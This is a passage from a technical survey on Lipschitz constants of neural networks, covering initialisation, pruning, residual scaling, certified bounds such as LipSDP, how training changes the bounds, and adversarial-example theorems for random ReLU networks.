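Pruning each weight, or setting it to zero, with probability s multiplies the variance of an entry by 1 − s. This multiplies the Jacobian norm by (1 − s)^(L/2), a 100,000-fold reduction for ten layers with 90% of the weights removed. Multiplying the remaining weights by 1/√(1 − s) restores the variance and returns the Jacobian norm to the limit for unpruned networks. The product bound also recovers, because for a fixed s the entries are still independent and have a finite fourth moment, so by the Bai–Yin law the top singular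 value is again 2√2.

The rescaling fails if too few weights remain. The theorem requires the share of remaining weights to be much larger than (ln n)⁴/n, which is probably stricter than necessary. In experiments at width 256, the rescaling stopped working at about 99% sparsity, when each unit keeps only two or three incoming weights.

The right multiplier depends on how we choose the weights to remove. If we keep the largest 10% of Gaussian weights, they retain 44% of the total squared size, so the multiplier should be 1/√0.44 ≈ 1.5. For random pruning it is √10 ≈ 3.2. (The paper's formula for this case, which is meant for extreme sparsity, gives 2.1. It is too large by a factor of √2 in the limit, because the proof understates the squared size of the largest Gaussian weights by a factor of two.)

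The other theorem allows correlated weights. The Jacobian norm keeps the same limit if the correlation between any two weights in a matrix is at most of order 1/(n (ln n)³). An example shows why the threshold is near 1/n. If all the weights have correlation ρ because they share a random term, that term adds a matrix whose entries are all equal. Its only non-zero singular value is typically about √(2ρn). At ρ = 1/n this is √2, which is no longer small compared with 2√2. So a correlation too small to notice between any two weights can change the top singular value when all n² weights share it.

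### Residual blocks

A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network called the branch, so it computes x + g(x). For two inputs x and y, the outputs differ by (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)), and the length of this sum is at most 1 + Lip(g) times the length of x − y. Bounding Lip(g) by the branch's own product bound gives the factor for one block:

1 + (product of the top singular values in the branch).

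Luo and colleagues prove the general rule for sums. Huang and colleagues state the same factor, but add the number of blocks to the product over all blocks. That extra term is unnecessary because the rule for compositions already covers a stack of blocks.

If a residual branch has two square Kaiming matrices with a ReLU between them, its product bound is 2√2 × 2√2 = 8. The skip connection raises the block's factor to 1 + 8 = 9, compared with 8 for two ordinary layers. It also raises the typical gain. The branch doubles the expected squared length of a small change, and its output is on average uncorrelated with the input, so each block triples the expected squared length.

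Multiplying each branch by a small number α prevents this growth. For L blocks, the product bound becomes (1 + 8α)^L and the typical gain becomes (1 + 2α²)^(L/2). The table lists the product bound first, then the typical gain.

| Blocks | α = 1 | α = 1/√L | α = 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 billion and 243 | 300,000 and 2.5 | 357 and 1.10 |
| 100 | 10^95 and 10^24 | 10^25 and 2.7 | 2,200 and 1.01 |
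| 1,000 | 10^954 and 10^239 | 10^98 and 2.7 | 2,890 and 1.00 |

The typical gain stays bounded with α = 1/√L, because random contributions from different blocks add up like independent errors. The product bound assumes that all the contributions point the same way, so it needs α = 1/L to stay bounded. With that scaling, a ReLU network's product bound stays below e⁸ ≈ 2,981 at any depth, since (1 + 8/L)^L < e⁸, and its typical gain does not vanish. However, each branch then has very little effect at the start of training.

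### Choosing the variance from the top singular value

The variance rules so far set the typical gain, and the top singular value is a by-product. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) instead sets the top singular value directly. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, the top singular values of W and of each training update ΔW should be of order √(m/n). The aim is for the entries of every hidden vector to be of order 1, and to change by an amount of order 1 during training, however wide the network is.

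The top singular value matters here because training updates align with the layer's input. For a single training example, a gradient descent update has only one non-zero singular value, and the direction it stretches is the layer's current input, so the update's gain on that input equals its worst-case gain. Yang and colleagues found that even with large batches of images, the updates to a layer of 300 units had an effective rank below 10.

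For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the condition reads σ(√m + √n) ≈ √(m/n). Up to a constant factor, this gives

σ = (1/√n) × min(1, √(m/n)).

In square and expanding layers, this matches Kaiming initialisation apart from the constant. In contracting layers the weights are smaller, most of all in the output row, where the standard deviation falls from order 1/√N to order 1/N.

This removes the width from the product bound, because the hidden widths cancel when we multiply the ratios √(m/n) along the network, leaving 1/√d for a single output. With the constant √2, which Yang and colleagues mention as typical for ReLU networks, the example network's bound falls from 255,000 to 2,550. However, the output row is also 100 times shorter, so the gradient at a fixed input shrinks by the same factor, and the bound is still about 180,000 times the gradient's length.

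The condition also doesn't determine how the bound depends on depth, because "of order" allows an unspecified constant factor at each layer. With a constant of √2 in this formula, each square layer still contributes a factor of 2.83.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, extend the condition to residual networks that grow in both width and depth. (μP, the maximal update parametrisation, is a set of scaling rules equivalent to the condition of Yang and colleagues. It lets people tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a large one.) Consider a branch αW₂W₁, and let w₁ and w₂ be the top singular values of its matrices, adjusted for shape, and u₁ and u₂ those of their updates. One training step changes the branch by three terms, of sizes αu₂w₁, αw₂u₁ and αu₂u₁. For L blocks to change the output by an amount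 of order 1, with every term contributing as much as possible, each term must be of order 1/L. Multiplying the first two sizes and dividing by the third gives

αw₂w₁ = (αu₂w₁)(αw₂u₁)/(αu₂u₁), which is of order 1/L.

The initial weights must follow the same 1/L scaling that keeps the product bound from growing with depth, although Zheng and colleagues derive it from the training updates. If a branch has only one matrix, there is no term with two updates, and an initial size of 1/√L is also allowed.

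The 1/L rule was derived for linear networks and a single training step, then extended under further assumptions. In experiments with GPT-2-style language models, it gave stable training, and its best settings carried over from small models to large ones. With the 1/√L rule or standard initialisation, training was often unstable or the best settings did not carry over.

### Normalisation and attention

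Transformers contain two kinds of layer whose Lipschitz constants do not follow from the largest singular values of their weights.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the entries are nearly equal, this division magnifies small differences by up to 1/√ε. For ε = 0.00001, a common choice, the factor is 316, and ten such layers multiply the product bound by 10^25. If ε is zero, no finite bound exists. Normalisation also weakens the link between the weights and the network's sensitivity. Doubling the matrix before a normalisation layer doubles that matrix's factor in the product bound but hardly changes the output.

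Self-attention in its usual form has no finite Lipschitz constant. The output at each position in a text is a weighted average over all positions, and the weights depend on dot products between the inputs. These dot products are quadratic in the input, so their slopes grow without limit. For example, take three positions with the one-number inputs t, a and −a, and let the weights be proportional to the exponentials of the products. At t = 0, the output at the first position changes at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3 as t changes, which is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. A bound therefore requires either a limit on the size of the inputs or a modified form of attention.

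Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the attention and residual connections, removed layer normalisation, and limited the weight matrices' top singular values throughout training. They mostly used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known top singular value, so even ordinary weight decay enforces a limit. If each step multiplies a weight matrix by 1 − λη and adds an update with a top singular value of at most η, the matrix's top singular value settles at or below 1/λ.

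Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10, measuring vectors by root-mean-square size instead of Euclidean length. It predicted 21% of the next tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to loosen the constraints until the bound was 10^264. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the loosened model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one.

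## What do measurements show at the start and during training?

In practice, people bound a network's Lipschitz constant from above with the product bound and from below with the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of inputs. Khromov and Singh tracked both bounds from initialisation to the end of training, for networks ranging from one hidden layer to ResNet-50.

The largest ratio of output change to input change across pairs of inputs is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. It is weaker than the bound from Jacobians because each ratio measures only the average change along the line between two inputs. In one small network, the pairs gave a bound of 0.165 before training and the Jacobians gave 0.369. After 50,000 epochs, the bounds were 8.8 and 19.4.

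Computing the Jacobian of an ImageNet classifier at every training image takes nearly as much compute as training the network. There are about 1.2 million images, and each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh therefore used 200,000 images for ResNet-50. To estimate the error, they computed the Jacobian norm at every image for ResNet-18, a smaller trained network. Random subsets of 200,000 images gave a lower bound of 249 on average, about 11% below the value for the full set.

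### The bounds before training

The smallest networks in the study have 40 inputs, one hidden layer, ten outputs and no biases. They classify MNIST1D, a set of short signals that represent the ten digits. For the network with 256 hidden units, the sampled lower bound starts at 0.369.

Khromov and Singh do not state the variance of the initial weights, but this value fits PyTorch's default of 1/(3n), where n is the fan-in. With that variance, the Jacobian at one input is close to a 10 by 40 Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/720, so its norm is about (√10 + √40)/√720 ≈ 0.35 if all ten outputs are on. With Kaiming weights, the norm would be six times larger.

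The same variance gives a product bound of about 1.4, so the two bounds start within a factor of four of each other. Widening the hidden layer to 65,536 units leaves the expected Jacobian norm at about 0.35 but raises the product bound, which grows as √N, to about 14.

Khromov and Singh also varied the depth, from one to five hidden layers of 64 units. From two layers on, the sampled bound at initialisation fell roughly as depth to the power −2.5, while the product bound rose as depth to the power 0.3. PyTorch's default initialisation again explains most of both trends. With it, each extra layer multiplies a typical change by 0.41 and the product bound by about 1.13, which corresponds to fitted powers of about −2.9 and 0.4. Under Kaiming initialisation, the sampled bound would stay roughly flat and the product bound would grow much faster, with a fitted power of about 3.3. Measurements of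 how sensitivity depends on depth therefore mean little unless the initial variance is also known.

In ResNet-50, whose product bound starts at about 10²⁷, the gap between the two bounds reaches about 40 orders of magnitude at its widest.

### Tighter certified bounds

Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can lower the upper bound while keeping it guaranteed to hold. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. For one hidden layer, LipSDP works as follows.

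1. Take two inputs that differ by δ. For hidden unit i, let a_i be the difference in what the unit receives and b_i the difference in what it puts out. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so b_i(a_i − b_i) ≥ 0.
2. Choose a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each unit and look for a number ρ such that ‖W₁b‖² + 2 Σ λ_i b_i(a_i − b_i) ≤ ρ‖δ‖² for all vectors δ and b, with a = W₀δ. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the output change ‖W₁b‖ is at most √ρ ‖δ‖.
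3. Both sides are quadratic in δ and b, so the inequality holds exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. A solver finds the λ_i that allow the smallest ρ.

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation does not enlarge a change in its input. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the product bound corresponds to one choice of the λ_i. The best choice of the λ_i therefore never gives a worse bound than the product.

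LipSDP-Neuron uses one λ per unit and LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer. A third variant, LipSDP-Network, also couples pairs of units, but ReLU can violate the inequality it relies on. Suppose two units have preactivations 1 and 0 for one network input, and 0 and −1 for another. The preactivations differ by 1 in both cases, but the units' outputs differ by 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The inequality requires the difference in outputs to stay the same whenever the difference in preactivations does, so LipSDP-Network does not guarantee an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

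Even the valid variants of LipSDP cannot give a bound below the top singular value of W_L ⋯ W₀, the Lipschitz constant of the network without its activations, because they allow every unit to have slope 1 at once. Fazlyab and colleagues treated this value as a lower bound on the true constant and concluded that the true constants of their trained networks lay close to it. However, a ReLU network can have a smaller constant than its linear counterpart, as an earlier example showed, so agreement between LipSDP and the linear network does not determine the true constant.

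LipSDP is also slow. The computation it needs grows as the fourth power of both depth and width. In the tests in *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), LipSDP-Neuron could not finish within 15 minutes on a network with 30 layers of 80 units. The ECLipsE method replaces the large problem with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula and took about 16 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 units.

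For the random networks with 60 units per layer in *ECLipsE*, the certified bound was 84% of the product bound at two layers (1.207 against 1.433) and 49% at 100 layers (4.388 against 8.890). LipSDP-Neuron gave similar values in the cases where it finished.

Independent Gaussian weights with mean zero should give a much larger reduction. For wide square layers, the random-matrix formulas imply that ECLipsE-Fast gives a reduction of about 22% per layer, which compounds to a factor of order 10¹¹ over 100 layers. The test networks probably did not have such weights. Syed and Hu used the same generator and tried a variant that replaces each top singular value with sums of absolute values along the rows of a matrix. On a network of 100 layers with 100 units each, it gave 67.6, compared with 74.6 for ECLipsE-Fast. Row sums work this well only if the entries mostly share a sign. With mean-zero Gaussian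 weights, they would be more than twice the top singular value at each layer. When the weights mostly share a sign, the top singular directions of successive layers line up, which makes the product bound nearly right.

For the example network with 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 10,000 units and Kaiming weights, the same formulas give the following estimates.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 255,000 |
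| ECLipsE-Fast | about 19,000 |
| Floor for LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer | 45 |
| Gradient length at a fixed input | 1.41 |

The floor on these methods' bounds grows by a factor of √2 with each Kaiming layer because it leaves out the ReLU masks, which halve the squared length. The methods therefore cannot certify the very slow growth with depth proved for wide networks. The ECLipsE-Fast bound grows by a factor of about 2.2 per layer, instead of 2.83.

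### How training changes the bounds

Training greatly increases both bounds. Khromov and Singh trained the MNIST1D networks with stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. The table gives the growth from initialisation to the end of training, averaged over four runs.

| Hidden units | Sampled lower bound | Product bound |
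|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

The difference between the two bounds grows during training, which Khromov and Singh describe as the bounds drifting apart, but at width 256 their ratio hardly changes. If the weights start at PyTorch's default variance, the ratio at width 65,536 falls from about 40 to about 10. The wide network's product bound starts high because of the √N factor, and training adds proportionally less to it.

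In one run at width 256, the sampled bound rose from 0.369 to 24.2 during training, so the initial value is about 1.5% of the final one. Cross-entropy encourages large outputs and hence large weights, but the bounds also grew when the networks minimised squared error, which does not encourage large outputs.

This growth is hard to reconcile with the lazy regime, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. Khromov and Singh measured how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move away from initialisation, and found a rate of at most 4.7 across 470 training examples. If the linear approximation held throughout, the weights would have to move at least 5.1 to account for the increase, which is more than half the weight vector's initial length of about 9.4 at PyTorch's default variance.

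Training can reverse the effect of depth. At initialisation, the sampled bound for a network with five hidden layers of 64 units is about a tenth of the bound for a network with two. After training, it is about six times as large as the shallower network's.

The effect of width after training is not monotonic either. The sampled bounds below come from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with one run at each width.

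| Width (channels in the first layer) | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The peak lies near the width, between 11 and 12, at which the number of weights equals the number of training images. Narrower networks cannot fit all the images, while wider ones have enough weights to fit them smoothly. Test error follows a similar curve, known as double descent. The bounds also rose with more training examples, and the Adam optimiser produced much larger bounds than plain stochastic gradient descent. None of these effects can be determined from the initial weights.

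For ResNet-50, the product bound becomes less informative as training goes on. In the fitted trends, the product bound increases 20-fold over the last 30 of 90 epochs, while the sampled bound increases only 1.2-fold.

### Why the product bound grows

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) models the product bound under stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses a small random batch of examples. If u and v are the top left and right singular vectors of a weight matrix W, a small update ΔW changes the top singular value by uᵀ ΔW v to first order. The average gradient therefore raises the bound only as far as it strengthens the direction that W already stretches most.

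A second effect comes from the noise that random batches add to the gradient. The top singular value is a convex function of the matrix, so random changes with mean zero cannot lower it on average. In the simplest case, the output row, a random step with mean zero raises the expected squared length by the step's mean squared length. Near the end of training, the average gradient vanishes but the noise may not. Luo derives from this that the product bound can grow without limit.

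This may not happen in every network. If a network fits every training example perfectly, the gradients of the individual batches also vanish, and so does the noise. Weight decay also lowers the bound.

In Luo's model, changes in the logarithm of the product bound add up over the training steps, so the bound at any time is its starting value multiplied by a factor that training determines. The starting value alone is not a good predictor of the later bound, because this factor depends on the network. It was 66 for the narrow MNIST1D network and 10 for the wide one. Luo and colleagues still treat the evolution of the Lipschitz constant during training as an open question.

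Limiting how far the weights move during training limits the growth of the Lipschitz constant. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU. If the learning rate (the step size) eventually decays exponentially, the later steps together move the weights only a limited distance. With standard Gaussian initial weights and p hidden units, the Lipschitz constant then stays of order (√p + c)² throughout training, where √p comes from the initial weights and c reflects the learning-rate schedule and the number of examples. In the paper's small experiments, networks trained at a constant learning rate were about as smooth, so the decay may matter more for the proof than in practice.

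### What sampling can miss

Khromov and Singh argue that the sampled bound describes a network's behaviour around its data much better than the product bound does, and they tested this in several ways.

- For a classifier with two inputs, they computed the Jacobian norm at a million points covering the region around the data. The largest value was 144, compared with 136 at the 45 training points alone and a product bound of 389.
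- On MNIST1D, they added the test examples and a million mixtures of pairs of examples. The result stayed much closer to the original sampled bound than to the product bound.
- For ResNet-18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two.
- On CIFAR-10, they perturbed the training images with an adversarial attack. This raised the sampled bound by at most 5%, and for some networks lowered it.

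These tests make a much larger norm near the data less likely, but only the first covers its input region densely. A million points in two dimensions gives 1,000 along each axis, while the same spacing with the 40 inputs of MNIST1D would take 10¹²⁰ points. Mixtures of examples lie on the line segments between those examples, and an adversarial attack looks for misclassified inputs, which need not have the largest Jacobian norm. All of these searches could miss a small region with a very steep slope.

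Certified local bounds can rule out such a region close to a given input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant within a ball around one input, after first finding the range of slopes each unit can have inside the ball. In a small ball, most ReLU units cannot switch, so their slopes are fixed at 0 or 1, and the certified bound comes close to the Jacobian norm at the centre. Each certificate covers only its own ball, and the number of small balls needed to cover the whole input space again grows exponentially with the input dimension.

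## Does a large starting constant make a network easy to fool?

A large Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a classifier easy to fool. Suppose a network has one output f(x), whose sign gives the class. Multiplying the output row by 10 multiplies the Lipschitz constant, the gradient and the output by 10. The sign stays the same at every input, so the same perturbations fool the network.

How easily a network is fooled depends on the size of its gradient relative to its output. To flip the sign at x, a perturbation must change the output by at least |f(x)|, so its length must be at least |f(x)|/Lip(f). Rescaling f leaves this ratio unchanged.

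We can rescale every weight matrix this way in a ReLU network with zero biases. The Kaiming, LeCun and Glorot rules therefore give networks that make identical decisions if we use the same random numbers. Yet the product bound of the example network (100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 10,000 units) is 255,000 under the Kaiming rule and 1,100 under Glorot's.

Scale does matter if the biases are not zero or the activation is not homogeneous. In a deep network with PyTorch's default initialisation, the output depends mostly on the biases, so small changes to the input rarely flip the output's sign. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give the example of a unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. If the network's inputs are small enough, no unit reaches this threshold and a small perturbation has no effect.

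### Why a short step flips the sign

A ReLU network with zero biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, because doubling the input doubles the output. The output is therefore the length of the gradient, times the length of x, times the cosine of the angle between them. If x is chosen before the random weights are drawn, the gradient at x is equally likely to point in any direction, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, where d is the input dimension.

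If the gradient stayed constant, a step along it (or against it, if the output is positive) would flip the output's sign after a distance of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. The gradient's length cancels, which leaves about ‖x‖/√d. For a 784-pixel image (d = 784), this is 1/28 of the image's length. Random noise would need to be about as long as the image to flip the sign.

In the example network under Kaiming initialisation, an input of length 10 gives an output of about 1.4. The gradient is also about 1.4 long, so the step is about 1 long. The product bound guarantees only that no perturbation shorter than about 0.000006 can flip a typical output.

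The step cannot be much shorter than ‖x‖/√d. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that even a random linear function usually needs a perturbation of this order. For very wide ReLU networks with zero biases, dividing the typical output by the Lipschitz constant that Dirksen and colleagues established gives a minimum step of order ‖x‖/√(d ln(eL)). Such networks are easy to fool even though their Lipschitz constant is close to the smallest possible given the gradient at a typical input.

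The remaining difficulty is that the gradient changes along the step. In the example network, a step of length 1 turns the input by 0.1 radians. A rough calculation for very wide networks suggests that units switching on or off along the way reduce the step's effect by about a quarter, so the step has to be longer. With 784 inputs, the corresponding step turns the input by 0.036 radians, and the reduction is about 11%. High dimension therefore makes the network almost linear over a step of this size.

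### The theorems and their width assumptions

Each of these theorems fixes an input, draws the weights, and shows that a small perturbation very probably flips the sign.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first such result for Euclidean length. They followed the gradient in very small steps and showed that the output's sign flips within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires a fixed depth, and each layer's width must be a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. A random matrix that reduces the dimension this strongly has no small singular values, even after a mask removes a large share of its columns, so the gradient cannot become small. The proof also uses the largest singular values, whose product is only a constant at fixed depth, to limit how far the hidden vectors move and hence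 how many units switch off.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) then showed, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for wide random networks with one hidden layer. The result holds for any width below exponential in d with smooth activations, and for widths between about d log² d and exp(d^0.24) with ReLU.

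For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues also found a perturbation direction that does not depend on the input. It is the gradient of the linear network obtained by removing the activations. Since half the units are on at a typical input, the output changes about 71% as fast along this direction as along the true gradient, so the same direction works for most inputs.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed depth. The narrowest layer must be at least as wide as a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and that power grows with depth. The guaranteed step is still of order ‖x‖/√d, but its constant factor grows exponentially with depth. The proof builds nets at the narrowest layers because the hidden vectors vary in the fewest dimensions there.

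Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width. Their theorem covers any fixed depth, any widths that grow with d, and almost any continuous activation whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. They check that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas earlier proofs showed this in a whole ball around x. The gradient's direction depends on the weights, but, as in Pastur's setting, the first mask leaves most of W₀ random.

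Convolutional networks need different arguments because they reuse weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses rotations of the input's channels, which do not change the distribution of a random network. If the activation is odd, like tanh, exactly as many rotated inputs give a positive output as a negative one. In high dimension, almost every rotation is close to one in any given set containing half of all rotations, so a small rotation usually flips the sign. A version of this result holds for ReLU networks of fixed depth.

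Daniely's argument proves that an adversarial example exists but does not show how to find it. Daniely and Mehalel show that, with 95% probability, a single gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d produces one, where d is now the total number of input values. They assume smooth activations, fixed depth and widths that do not grow much from layer to layer. Their proof needs an upper bound on the largest singular value of a random convolution, which they obtain by analysing each frequency separately, as Sedghi and colleagues did.

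### A deep network that nobody can fool

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ hidden layers, and a suitable, very large width, is almost constant on the unit sphere. With probability at least 0.9, its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most a fraction of order √(log d / d). The output then has the same sign everywhere on the sphere, so no perturbation that stays on the sphere can flip it. Each ReLU layer brings the directions of different hidden vectors closer together, and after enough layers they nearly coincide. For d = 100, the theorem requires at least a million hidden layers, each with at least 10^160 units.

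The lower bound of Dirksen and colleagues also applies to networks this wide, so under Kaiming scaling the Lipschitz constant is of order √ln(eL), larger than for a shallow network. The steep slopes extend over distances too short to add up to a change of sign in the network's output.

This network gives every input the same class, so it is useless as a classifier. Montanari and Wu note that if each output sign covers a substantial part of the sphere, most inputs must have an adversarial example nearby. But in a deep network, a single gradient step may not find it, because the gradient changes too quickly.

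### What survives training

Daniely and Schacham also trained ReLU networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units per hidden layer, to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They scaled the images to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d is 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. This agrees with the theory for random networks, but it does not show that the random starting weights made the trained networks easy to fool.

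*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) describes a setting where the starting weights still make a trained network easy to fool. The data lie in a low-dimensional subspace of the input space. Each gradient update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes the part of that vector perpendicular to the data. The random weights that remain give the trained network large gradients in those perpendicular directions. A smaller initial scale or a penalty on large weights can make the network more robust to perturbations in these directions. The initial scale matters because training sets the size of the output on the data but leaves the perpendicular weights at their initial size.

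### Do width and depth hurt?

Several papers draw apparently opposite conclusions about architecture, partly because they study different quantities.

| Work | Quantity | Networks | Effect of width | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, theorem | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Untrained | Bound grows | Bound grows exponentially |
| Wu and colleagues | Upper bound on sensitivity near an input | Very wide, close to their initial weights | Bound grows | Bound grows polynomially |
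| Zhu and colleagues | Upper bound on the average response to random changes | Lazy regime | Bound rises, then falls | Depends on the initialisation |
| Huang and colleagues, experiments | Accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained | Depends on the stage | Depends on the stage |

Huang and colleagues infer from the product bound that wider and deeper networks are less robust. Their experiments use adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack perturbs at each step. The base network, WRN-34-10, is a residual image classifier with three stages of five blocks each. They set each stage to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. They then measured accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

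Parameter count was a poor predictor of robustness. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and networks with about 20 million differed in robustness by about six percentage points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness, and so did removing the last stage entirely.

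Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its original width worked about as well as making it shallower, with fewer parameters. Huang and colleagues then scaled the width of this improved design up and down.

| Width scale | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
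| 1.5 | 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Wider networks of this shape were more robust, although the gain had almost stopped by the last row. A network of the standard shape and similar size (66 million parameters) reached 53.09%. The new shape had a smaller advantage against AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, with 50.03% compared to 49.18% for the standard shape.

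The product bound does not explain these results, because it gives the last stage no special role. Huang and colleagues also measured how much an attack changed the output relative to the largest change in any pixel, averaged over test images. Narrowing the first stage lowered this ratio at that stage's output but not at the output of the whole network. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover interactions between non-adjacent layers.

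In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu and colleagues divide robustness into classifying an image correctly and stability, which means keeping the same answer under attack. The smallest network in the table above was more stable than the larger ones, but it made more mistakes on clean images. Wu and colleagues argue that width reduces stability and that wider networks therefore need stronger regularisation.

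According to Zhu and colleagues, the √(NL) upper bound behind this argument requires N/(log N)⁶ to be at least L¹², which for ten layers means a width of about 10²². For zero-bias networks that wide, the Lipschitz constant at initialisation does not grow with width, so the growing bound is not evidence that wider networks start out more sensitive.

For one output, L weight matrices and Kaiming weights, Zhu and colleagues' own bound on the average response, per unit of perturbation size, is of order

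√(L³N/d) · exp(−N/L³) + √(1/d).

This rises with the width N until N = L³/2, which is 500 for a depth of L = 10, and then falls towards a constant. It grows polynomially with depth unless N is much larger than L³.

However, the exact root-mean-square response of an untrained Kaiming network is the same at every width and depth. The rise and fall must therefore come from training or from slack in the proof. Training seems to play a part, because Zhu and colleagues also observed the pattern in networks with 16 to 16,384 units per layer trained on handwritten digits.

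Under the LeCun rule, Zhu and colleagues' bound shrinks exponentially with depth, and they conclude that depth helps robustness. At initialisation this benefit is only a matter of scale, because the output shrinks by the same factor as the gradient and the distance to a change of sign stays the same. Zhu and colleagues also caution that the shrinking signal makes deep networks hard to train.

### The law of robustness

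Other work gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that any network with one hidden layer of m units that fits n noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). Fitting 10,000 examples with 100 units would then require a constant of at least order 10, while 10,000 units would allow one of order 1. Bubeck and Sellke proved a general version for models with p parameters and d-dimensional inputs, in which the lower bound is of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. Their result requires the parameters to be at most polynomially large, and they constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the bound.

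Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, removed this restriction for networks with one hidden layer and piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, though the bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Once we merge units that switch on the same hyperplane, the merged unit's coefficient determines how much the network's slope jumps there. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant K cannot jump by more than 2K, so a small constant limits all the coefficients. The functions that remain are too few to fit random noise.

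The law applies to any network that fits noisy data, whatever method produced its weights. An untrained network does not fit the data, so the law does not bound its Lipschitz constant. Geuchen and colleagues stress that the law also gives only a lower bound, so a network large enough to fit the data robustly need not do so. Shmalo constructs a network with 2n hidden units that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data with a bounded Lipschitz constant, which proves that such weights exist but not that training finds them.
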